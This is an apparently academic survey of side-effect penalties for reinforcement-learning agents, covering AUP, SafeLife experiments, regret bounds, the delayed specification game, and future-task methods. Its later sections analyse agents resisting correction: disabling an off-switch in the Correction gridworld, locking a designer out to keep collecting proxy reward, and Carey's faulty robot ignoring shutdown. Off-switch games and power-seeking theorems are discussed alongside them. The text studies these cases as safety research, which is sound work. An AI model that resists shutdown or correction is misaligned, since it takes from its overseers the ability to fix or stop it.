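None of these experiments measured regret over a specification game. The agents received a fixed score of 1 for the task and −2 for the side effect, and nobody corrected the reward and then let them continue. The random rewards were also not the agents' only guidance. Turner acknowledged to AXRP that comparing actions with doing nothing gives the agent a little information, namely that leaving things alone is good for its ability to do the right thing later.

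### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* and thought AUP needed more research before it could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but a separate side-effect score measures how much the agent changes them from how they would have developed without it.

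These levels have billions of states, too many for an agent to learn a separate random reward for each one. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each image of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could obtain, then trained on the AUP reward. The table compares the results with ordinary training.

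| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of those under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value. It did better than AUP on side effects in the last two tasks, but earned less reward. AUP's advantage was clearest when new cells appeared at random. The simpler method usually earned no reward there, because much of the change it penalised was outside the agent's control.

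The table shows how the agents performed on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test on the easiest task, where every episode used a new level, AUP reduced side effects by 22% with the same reward as ordinary training, using the AUP setting that best preserved reward.

On the easiest task, task reward fell from 30.9 with one auxiliary reward to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. With four, the agent also caused more side effects than with one. These results are hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation that random rewards work because they sample how an action affects rewards in general, since more of them should then give a better estimate. Turner and colleagues were surprised, and wrote only that they "suspect" attainable values are heavily correlated across rewards.

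They also considered that the penalty may have improved the results by aiding training, since AUP agents sometimes learned the task faster than agents without a penalty. The choice of auxiliary reward also mattered. A random projection of the image, without the trained network, cut side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random but only slightly in the other tasks.

### Later uses of the method

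*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the full state of the world. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to a person, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The impact penalty compares the agent's expected auxiliary scores before and after an action. These scores rate the state itself, while the original AUP penalty uses what the agent could attain from that state. Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights defers and keeps its impact low, and the proof doesn't depend on a particular choice of auxiliary scores. The proof doesn't bound regret under an unknown true reward, so it leaves the correlation between attainable values unproved.

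*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. Its agent first rules out plans that would harm the people it is meant to care for, then pursues its own objective among the remaining plans.

Turner also came to see the method as more limited. In a 2021 note added to the essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner predicted that the method would solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for AI below human level, but expected trouble when effects occur far from the agent. A robot's auxiliary values fall if it breaks a machine it could have used, but they may not change if it causes damage on the other side of the world.

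### What closeness to the true reward guarantees

A guarantee is possible if one auxiliary reward resembles R*. Suppose Rᵢ is within e of R* for every state and action. Then the earlier bound for a proxy's largest error implies that any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most e/(1 − γ). Attainable values also differ by at most this amount, because the best policy under one reward is also available under the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* uses the same step to compare average attainable values under two distributions of rewards.

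Write A*(s) for the attainable value of R* in state s and Aᵢ(s) for that of Rᵢ. If the agent moves from s to s′ and Aᵢ falls by at most d, then

A*(s) ≤ Aᵢ(s) + e/(1 − γ)

A*(s′) ≥ Aᵢ(s′) − e/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A*(s) − A*(s′) ≤ d + 2e/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and d = 1, the attainable value of R* falls by at most 3 on a scale of 100.

A random reward is almost never within 0.1 of the true reward R* in every state. The grid with the off-switch has about 19 states. In each one, a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a 20% chance of being that close to R*, so the chance of a match in all 19 is at most 0.2¹⁹, or about 5 in 100 trillion. Even a match would guarantee little, because at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996 the error term is 50 on a scale of 250. If five random rewards protect R*, it must be because their attainable values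 fall when that of R* falls.

### Averages over random rewards

The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* treats the auxiliary rewards as a sample from a distribution, so the average penalty estimates how much an action changes attainable value across the distribution. By a standard sampling bound, 30 auxiliary rewards put this estimate within a quarter of the full range at least 95% of the time. Getting within a twentieth of the range at the same confidence takes about 740. With five rewards, the bound gives no useful guarantee that the estimate is even within a quarter.

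Suppose R* is a random draw from the same distribution. If an action changes attainable value by δ on average, the expected fall for R* is at most δ, and the chance of a fall larger than x is at most δ/x. If the average change is 2% of the scale, for instance, R* has at most a 10% chance of losing more than 20%. If R* comes from a different distribution, but no set of rewards is more than M times as likely under it as under the original, the expected fall is at most Mδ. M plays the same role as the coverage constant in Gleave and colleagues' regret bound, and it is just as hard to know. A designer's true reward does not resemble a set of independent random numbers, so M may be enormous.

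Averages can also hide large losses. Suppose an agent that hardly discounts can go to any of n states and stay there. If each state's reward is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent picks the state with the highest reward, which is n/(n + 1) on average. If an action permanently closes off half of 20 states, this average falls from 0.952 to 0.909. With 1,000 states it falls only from 0.999 to 0.998, because one of the remaining 500 is nearly always almost as good as the best one lost. But if R* rewards only one of the lost states, the attainable value under R* falls to zero in both cases. The SafeLife experiments didn't test this, because their auxiliary reward came from a network that compressed whole images, not from a separate random number for each state.

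Raising λ may not help either. The thesis proves that a step the agent can reverse in one move changes attainable value by less than 1 on average. At γ = 0.996 that limit is only 0.4% of the scale, but it is about four times the average loss from closing off half of the 1,000 states.

Since random rewards contain no information about what is good, any protection has to come from the way the environment works. In the four-state press example, the robot stays at the bench once it arrives, whether or not the press is broken. A random reward is as likely to favour one of these two states as the other, so breaking the press doesn't lower average attainable value. A working press adds an option only if the robot can also break it later in the model.

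### Goals that one state serves together

Protecting two goals separately doesn't protect their combination. Suppose a robot can settle in one of three workshops. The first makes one bolt per step, the second makes one nut, and the third makes one of each. One auxiliary reward gives 1 per bolt, the other gives 1 per nut, and R* is their equal mixture, which gives 0.5 for each bolt and each nut. At γ = 0.99, the robot can attain a value of 100 under any of the three rewards if it settles at once.

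| Reward | Attainable value with all three workshops | Without the third |
|---|---|---|
| Bolts only | 100 | 100 |
| Nuts only | 100 | 100 |
| Equal mixture (R*) | 100 | 50 |

An action that closes the third workshop leaves both auxiliary values unchanged, so the AUP penalty is zero, but the attainable value of R* falls by half. This is consistent with the closeness bound, which allows a loss of 100 because each auxiliary reward differs from the mixture by 0.5 in some workshop.

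The loss is larger with more goals. If one workshop served ten equally weighted goals and every other workshop served only one, closing the first would leave each goal fully attainable on its own but reduce the mixture's attainable value by 90%. The designer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed cares about several attributes at once, so that example is closer to this case than to a single goal. Adding the right mixture to the auxiliary list would solve the problem, but a designer who knew that mixture would already know R*.

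### When the agent can go back

Reversible actions have a guarantee that doesn't depend on correlation. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and can always return within k steps. It can go back and then do whatever it would have done from s, so for any reward between 0 and 1

A(s) − A(s′) ≤ (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a version that covers changes in both directions. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can return within five steps loses at most 4.9 out of 100, whatever the true reward is.

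*On Avoiding Power-Seeking* extends this to regret. If the designer corrects the agent perfectly after t steps, and the agent can always get back to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k) under every reward. For t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is 14% at γ = 0.99 and 1.5% at γ = 0.999. The bound doesn't require an auxiliary reward. But many useful actions, such as cutting metal or using up fuel, are irreversible, so an agent that always had to be able to return could do little.

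A weaker condition is often enough when the agent has to choose between two states. The robot can break a working machine but cannot repair a broken one. Keeping the machine working is therefore safer for nearly any objective, because at worst the robot has to break it later.

Keeping options open can also cause some regret. Suppose the ten-round factory has another possible objective, D, which gives a reward of 1 per round from round two onwards while the machine is gone, perhaps because the designer needs the floor space. Breaking the machine later takes one round. Under D, a robot that took the shortcut gets 1 + 9 = 10. A robot that took the detour breaks the machine in round two and gets 0.9 + 8 = 8.9, so its regret is 1.1. In a longer game, this regret would stay the same, whereas the shortcut's regret under A would keep growing.

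### Options that expire

Some options disappear while the agent waits. Objective E pays 9 only if the robot breaks the machine in round one. For example, the machine might be about to leak and ruin stock worth 9, and breaking it in round two would be too late to prevent the leak. Under E, the shortcut earns 10 and the detour earns 0.9, so the detour's regret is 9.1.

| True objective | Attainable from round two, machine intact | Attainable from round two, machine broken | Regret of shortcut | Regret of detour |
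|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| E | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9.1 |

Without E, the detour's regret is never above 1.1. Adding E to the list of possible objectives makes the detour's worst case slightly higher than the shortcut's. A robot that minimises worst-case expected regret would then take the shortcut with a probability of about 51% and the detour otherwise, which limits that regret to 4.5. These probabilities are almost the same as in the corridor with two doors.

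AUP doesn't penalise the loss under E, because doing nothing in round one also lets the stock spoil. Adding E to the auxiliary list gives the robot even more reason to take the detour. The shortcut raises the attainable value of E from 0 to 9 compared with doing nothing, and AUP penalises increases.

If the baseline were the starting state, the penalty would include the loss of the expired option. With all five objectives as auxiliary rewards, the penalty would be 10 for the detour and 18 for the shortcut. But this baseline penalises every change from the starting state, including changes people want, which is why it led the gridworld agent to stop the pallet.

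Turner told AXRP that methods for avoiding side effects will have "a lot of trouble" when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on its true goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* describes an environment where the agent must commit before it can be corrected. One direction leaves more options open, but the worst-case proportional regret is as high as possible whichever way the agent goes. The thesis therefore drops worst-case regret as the aim in such environments. Preferring the direction with more options needs a different justification, such as judging that objectives like A are more likely than objectives like E.

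## Acting before the true reward is revealed

Once E is possible, the shortcut and the detour have nearly the same worst-case regret, about 9. But if the five objectives are equally likely, expected regret is 3.56 for the shortcut and 2.06 for the detour. The detour has lower expected regret until the probability of E reaches about 31%, with the remaining probability split equally among the other four objectives. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give the agent a prior over possible objectives and work out how it should act until it learns the true reward.

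### The delayed specification game

Their model is a type of assistance game, in which a person knows the true reward function and an agent tries to earn as much of that reward as possible without knowing it. The delayed version has four parts:

1. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions, one of which is true.
2. It acts for a while without learning anything more about the reward.
3. At a random time t, the person reveals the whole true reward function. The timing doesn't depend on what the agent has done.
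4. From then on, the agent follows an optimal policy for that reward.

The only open question is how the agent should act before the true reward is revealed. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a customer, who waits where they can quickly reach many likely trips, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

The agent maximises expected true reward over the whole game. This also minimises its expected regret under the prior (its Bayesian regret), because the comparator's value doesn't depend on what the agent does. The comparator uses the true reward from the beginning, so even the agent's best policy usually has some expected regret.

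### How the value splits

Suppose the revelation comes at time t, when the agent is in state sₜ. Under the true reward R, the agent's total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ × (attainable value of R from sₜ)

Until time t, the agent has no information about which reward is true, so its path can't depend on R. Averaging over the prior therefore replaces each R(s) with the mean reward R̄(s), and the attainable value with its mean over the prior, Ā(s). Averaging over the revelation time and the agent's path as well gives

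Expected value = E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ), summed over i below t ] + E[ γᵗ Ā(sₜ) ]

The agent has to balance immediate reward, measured by the mean reward, against being in a good position when it learns the true reward. In the ten-round factory with objectives A, B and C equally likely, the shortcut earns 1 and leaves a mean attainable value of 3, for a total of 4. The detour earns 0.9 and leaves a mean attainable value of 9, for a total of 9.9.

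Ā(s) is usually higher than the value of planning with the mean reward, because the agent can choose a different policy for each reward once it knows which is true. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) applies the same fact to an agent that can refine its own values before choosing. If the agent finds that options it had treated as one differ in value, it does better by picking the best of them than by accepting their average.

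Turner and colleagues write the second term with a quantity they call POWER, which is average attainable value without the current state's reward, rescaled to the size of one step's reward:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (Ā(s) − R̄(s))

They leave out the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Sometimes only one side of the trade-off matters. If the mean reward is the same in every state, as it is when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent only needs to protect its POWER. If POWER is the same everywhere, or the revelation is so distant that it hardly matters, the agent should plan with the mean reward.

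### A fixed chance at each step

The problem becomes much simpler if the person reveals the reward with the same probability p at every step after the start. The agent is still uninformed after step i with probability (1 − p)ⁱ, and the revelation comes exactly at step i with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹. State sᵢ therefore adds

(1 − p)ⁱ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ γⁱ Ā(sᵢ)

to the expected value. Multiplying everything by 1 − p doesn't change which policy is best, and turns this into

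((1 − p)γ)ⁱ × [ (1 − p) R̄(sᵢ) + p Ā(sᵢ) ]

This is the value formula for an ordinary MDP whose reward is (1 − p) × mean reward + p × mean attainable value, and whose discount factor is (1 − p)γ. Known algorithms solve ordinary MDPs efficiently, whereas problems with hidden information are intractable in general. The agent still needs the mean attainable value Ā(s), which means solving a separate MDP for each reward in the prior, or for a sample of those rewards.

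A constant p also means that the time already spent waiting gives no information about the remaining wait, so the best action depends only on the current state. By contrast, an agent that expected a correction at exactly step 10 might collect reward for eight steps and then move to a better position. If the designer knows only the average waiting time, Turner and colleagues recommend setting p to 1 divided by that time, which assumes the least about when the true reward will be revealed.

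### A room with no exit

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot starts at a dock that gives no reward. Objectives A, B and C are again equally likely, but with different rewards than before. From the dock, the robot can enter a room it can never leave, which gives 1 per step under C and 0.25 under A or B. It can also go to any of three workstations, one for each objective, and move freely between them. Each workstation gives 1 per step under its own objective and 0 under the others.

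| | Mean reward | Mean attainable value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1/2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Any workstation | 1/3 | 28/3 | 1 |

The room is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5. At a workstation, the robot can attain 10 if it is already at the right one and 9 if it has to move first, which averages 28/3. Putting these numbers into the new reward gives

Room: (1 − p)/2 + 5p = 1/2 + 4.5p

Workstation: (1 − p)/3 + 28p/3 = 1/3 + 9p

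The workstations are better when p exceeds 1/27, or about 3.7%. The robot should then keep its options open, even though the room gives a higher average reward at every step before the true reward is revealed.

| Chance of revelation per step | Average wait | Expected regret, room | Expected regret, workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 steps | 4.5 | 5.50 |
| 1/27 | 27 steps | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 4.5 | 3.16 |
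| 50% | 2 steps | 4.5 | 1.09 |

The regret from choosing the room never changes, because a robot that can't leave can't act on what it learns about the true reward. For other discount factors, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(3γ). At γ = 0.99 it falls to 1/297, so a more patient robot would keep its options open even if it expected to wait nearly 300 steps to learn the true reward.

Below the threshold, the policy with the lower expected regret has the higher worst-case regret. Choosing the room gives a regret of 6.75 under A or B. A robot that picks a workstation at random and waits there has the same expected regret under all three objectives, and this expected regret never exceeds 6, no matter how late the true reward is revealed.

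### Why the solution is not the AUP penalty

The game's solution can be written in a form that resembles attainable utility preservation. Let the baseline be any fixed policy, such as doing nothing from the start. An agent solves the game if it is optimal, at discount factor (1 − p)γ, for the reward

R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) × [ Ā(baseline's state at step i) − Ā(sᵢ) ]

where the baseline's term is an average if chance affects where it ends up. The mean reward takes the place of the proxy, and p/(1 − p), the odds of a revelation at the next step, take the place of the weight λ. At the threshold in the room example, these odds are 1 to 26.

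*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an earlier version of this result and remarks that the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is a mistake, because the odds shrink to zero as p does. An agent that expects to wait longer should give options less weight at each step, which is why the robot enters the room when p is small.

The resemblance to AUP is also partly superficial. The game's solution subtracts the baseline's attainable value, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any baseline would give the same policies. In AUP the baseline matters a great deal, as the gridworlds with the pallet and the vase showed, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The game's solution rewards gains, so an agent following it would try to increase its POWER, which can be dangerous.

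Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing side-effect method as a solution to their game. They suggest that such methods may produce reasonable behaviour for many different priors, but leave it to others to prove when this is true.

### Scoring agents by a later correction

The game can be used to test AUP even without a derivation. Turner and colleagues trained one agent with AUP and another on the task reward alone in two of the earlier gridworlds, Options (the crate) and Damage (the person). They corrected each agent at step 10 and scored it by the true reward it had collected plus the discounted attainable value from its state at that point. Both agents have the same comparator, so a difference in score is also a difference in regret. The 2019 experiments had not measured this.

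They first used 1,000 random true rewards, each assigning every state an independent number between 0 and 1. Neither agent saw these rewards during training.

| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |

On the grids' scale of 250, AUP's mean advantage was about 6% in Options and 0.5% in Damage. In Damage, AUP won no more than about half the time, though some of its wins were large. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two grids differ. The test rewards came from the same distribution as AUP's 20 auxiliary rewards, which should have favoured AUP.

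They then used the reward that the designer of each grid presumably had in mind, 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. AUP was ahead by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. AUP was built to avoid side effects, so the last test is more informative. In it, they reversed the sign of that reward, which made the side effect desirable. AUP was behind by only 2 and 20, because it could still cause the side effect after the correction and lost only the reward it had missed in the first ten steps. An agent that has already pushed the crate into the corner can't undo that if the designer wanted the crate left alone.

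The tests provide little evidence about which version of the penalty is right. Turner and colleagues also tried removing the absolute value, so that the penalty discouraged gains in attainable value and rewarded losses, the opposite of the game's solution. This version produced the same policies as AUP in both grids. They didn't compare AUP with the best possible policy for the game, so the scores show an improvement over ordinary training but not how much regret remained.

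### Preparing for future tasks

Two years earlier, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had reached a similar formula in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their agent acts as if it will receive a second, unknown task in the same environment, starting from the state in which the first one ends. Each possible task is to reach one state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent can reach the goal in N steps, the task is worth γᴺ. The agent receives the average of these values as an extra reward, in full when the current task ends and multiplied by 1 − γ at each step before that.

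Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their result for a fixed chance p, with a uniform prior over reward functions that give reward in only one state. The main difference in purpose is that the current task remains correct and the new task follows it instead of replacing it.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that single-state goals cover most complicated ones, because an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. Their argument also applies to the workshop that makes both nuts and bolts, because closing it would make one goal state unreachable. But that loss would have very little weight under a uniform prior over the goal states of a large environment.

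An older idea is to reward the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This is the same method with a single future task, and it fails once the current task requires an irreversible action. For example, an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first one, so the reward no longer discourages it from causing further irreversible damage, such as a kitchen fire.

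### Interference and the baseline that removes it

Rewarding future options gives the agent a reason to stop people from using things up. If a person eats some food, every future task that needs that food becomes impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To test for it, they remove the current task's reward and check whether any policy then collects more of the reward for future options than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

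Their smallest example has two states. The baseline moves from the first to the second and can't return, while the agent could stay in the first and still be able to reach both. Staying is better unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be the future goal, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline from the start for the same number of steps. Both agents then try to reach the goal, and the agent gets the reward only when both have reached it. If the agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. Taking the food no longer helps, because the reference agent let the person eat it and so can never complete a task that needs it.

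The larger of N and N′ is at least N′, so no policy can earn more for a task than γ to the power N′, which is what the baseline earns. Doing nothing is therefore optimal when there is no current task. Subtracting the baseline's value, as in the reformulated game, could not have achieved this, because the agent would still get credit for options that exist only because it interfered.

The proof requires a deterministic environment. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person knock it over if that would have happened anyway, and otherwise leave the vase alone, so it needs to know what would have happened on this occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent's actions, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this in the real world.

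They tested the method in small grids. In one, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. In the others, the agent can break a vase, push a box into a corner, or trap two boxes while collecting two coins. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
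| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The last two rows use a network to estimate the value of future tasks, which is less reliable but needs less memory. On a grid with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The network version caused 1.04 side effects there, compared with 3 for ordinary training.

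With a uniform prior over goal states, an agent that solved the delayed specification game exactly would also interfere by taking the sushi. If the prior instead put most of its weight on rewards under which the person gets to eat, taking the sushi would lower the expected true reward, so the agent would leave it. The baseline makes up for a prior that leaves out what people are already doing.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a related formula. When the agent finishes, it receives its task reward plus the value of its final state to whoever acts next, averaged over a distribution of value functions. This can reward it for actively helping. Another version caps each value at its level in the starting state, which removes the reward for improvements on that state. But if the next person needs the sushi, the agent still has a reason to rescue it, since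 the sushi was there at the start.

### Where the prior comes from

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior, like the reward, will be hard for designers to specify. How much this matters depends on the environment. In the room example, raising the probability of C doesn't change the threshold of 1/27, because a robot that waits at C's workstation earns as much under C as it would in the room. But in the ten-round factory, being 99% sure of C was enough to change the robot's choice.

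*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* bounds how much a wrong prior can change POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state's POWER under two priors differs by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of rewards. The workstations have 0.5 more POWER than the room, so they keep their lead under every prior less than 0.25 away from the equal prior. But a prior of random numbers may be a distance of 1 from what a designer believes, and then the bound allows any difference. A second bound depends on how similar the rewards are, but it sums their differences over all states, so it is weak in large environments.

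The assumptions about how the true reward is revealed are just as important. Designers usually correct an agent because they have noticed a problem, so the timing depends on what the agent does. They also reveal what they want in pieces, and sometimes wrongly. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies an agent that learns gradually from noisy observations of one of two rewards. Delaying the choice is often optimal there too, especially when waiting loses little and the rewards are hard to tell apart. If observations are clearer from nearby, the agent may approach the reward that currently looks slightly worse to learn more about it. In the delayed specification game, the agent has no reason to look for information because its actions cannot reveal any.

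Others doubt that such methods can work outside small simulations. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that the future-task method requires the agent to observe the full state, and that uncertainties would accumulate until the agent could no longer calculate the reward properly. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has usually dealt with side effects by testing agents, for example with simulated tools that can do no real damage, and less often by training them.

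In a later version of AUP, Nayebi assumes the penalty rather than deriving it from the delayed specification game, so there is still no derivation from that game of a penalty that designers could use.

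## Whose options are kept, and whether correction stays possible

In the delayed specification game, the true reward arrives whatever the agent does. A real agent may be able to prevent the correction, and it often earns more proxy reward by doing so. Suppose the factory robot earns 1 unit of proxy reward per round for making product A over ten rounds, but the designer wants product B and will notice the mistake after three rounds. The robot collects 3 units if the designer corrects it and 10 if it locks the designer out. Its regret under the true reward is also 3 with the correction and 10 without it. In a longer game, its regret would keep growing only if it prevented the correction.

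Keeping options open doesn't prevent this. A robot that has locked everyone out can still make either product, but nobody can get it to switch. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER in the game may block a correction in order to keep pursuing its present objective. It may also move so far away that people can no longer easily reach it.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

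AUP penalises gains in attainable value as well as losses, partly to discourage agents from resisting correction. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, staying on raises almost every auxiliary value, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Correction. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and it can't reach its goal without doing so. The best outcome is therefore for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

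| Method | Disabled the switch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Yes | It has no penalty |
| AUP, looking nine steps ahead | No | Staying on is a large gain |
| AUP compared with never having acted | No | Staying on is a large gain |
| AUP penalising only decreases | Yes | Staying on lowers no auxiliary value |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Staying on makes no state harder to reach |
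| AUP looking one step ahead | Yes, unless λ was above 1 | The agent could wait a step and disable the switch then |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Yes, unless λ was above 1 | The agent could already disable the switch at the start |

A simplified case shows why looking ahead matters. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ = 0.996. The agent can attain 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step and disables it then, so the difference in a one-step comparison is only 1. With λ = 0.67, that lowers the agent's reward by 0.003. The longer comparison assumes the agent does nothing for the remaining steps, so the difference is between 250 and 0, which lowers the reward by about 0.67. Reaching the goal is worth only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 after its own penalty, which is less than the penalty for disabling the switch, so the agent no longer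 gains by disabling it.

If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1, the agent would gain by resisting shutdown, because the task reward would exceed the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lowering λ from a high value works only if there is a range of λ in which the agent is both safe and useful. Correction has no such range, because the agent cannot finish the task without resisting shutdown.

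### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward but is unsure what that reward is. The robot has planned an action worth U to the person. It can bypass the off-switch and act at once, which gives U, switch itself off, which gives 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

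Suppose the action is a shortcut worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting gives 1 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 0.9 on average. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The incentive also equals the expected regret of the best choice the robot could make without asking, since a rational person's decision leaves no regret.

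But if the person gives the wrong answer with probability m, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.4m, so the robot should wait only if m is below 36%. If the robot is 99% sure that the shortcut is harmless, the limit falls to about 5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and let π′ be its slope. The robot should wait if and only if

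σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(the person overrides the robot's best guess)

The left side is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is more likely to allow better actions. The right side is the loss the robot would expect if overrides were unrelated to U. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool fails the condition because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler doesn't know which actions are better.

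Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to defer to an irrational person and too much uncertainty makes it inefficient. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

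### When the robot's model of the reward is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the type of assistance game on which the off-switch game is based.)

In Carey's example, the person's reward depends on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This always exceeds 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of games, the robot has this error and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. The other games are worth at most 2 each, so the expected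 value is negative whatever the person does.

An off-switch makes no difference. The faulty robot calculates that shutdown is worth 0 and the risky action is worth at least 2, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. Evidence about θ doesn't help either, because the mistake is in how θ enters the reward.

Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to obey the switch. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. The best possible behaviour is worth 1.5 on average, so this policy has an expected regret of 0.6. Without the hard-coded override, expected regret is above 1.5.

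The override can also fail if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the switch works. The robot's calculations allow for human mistakes, so its expected reward is slightly higher where people can't switch it off. A large reward for shutting down removes this incentive, but then the correct robots also shut themselves down and produce nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if bypassing the switch slightly lowers its expected reward, but fails if bypassing it slightly raises that reward.

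These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they show that uncertainty about the reward protects people only from errors that the robot's model allows for. Similarly, a guarantee over a reward set requires the set to contain the true reward. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down appropriately if it knows the hidden variable that the person's preferences depend on, knows what the person has observed and can carry out the shutdown, and if the person never requests a needless one. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module than on a flawless model of human rewards. AUP doesn't require such a model, but it requires a good prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing.

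### Why most rewards favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result about when keeping options open is optimal. Suppose a robot that maximises average reward over an unlimited future can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three places, any of which it can stay in forever. If a reward function gives these four end states different values, there are 24 ways to shuffle those values among the states. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so the robot prefers the room in the other 18.

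The proof for more complicated environments pairs rewards by swapping values between states. Suppose the set of futures after one action contains a relabelled copy of the futures after another. Each reward that makes the smaller set better then has a partner that makes the larger set better, obtained by exchanging the values of the matching states. So among the shuffled versions of any reward that make one set strictly better than the other, at least half make the larger set better.

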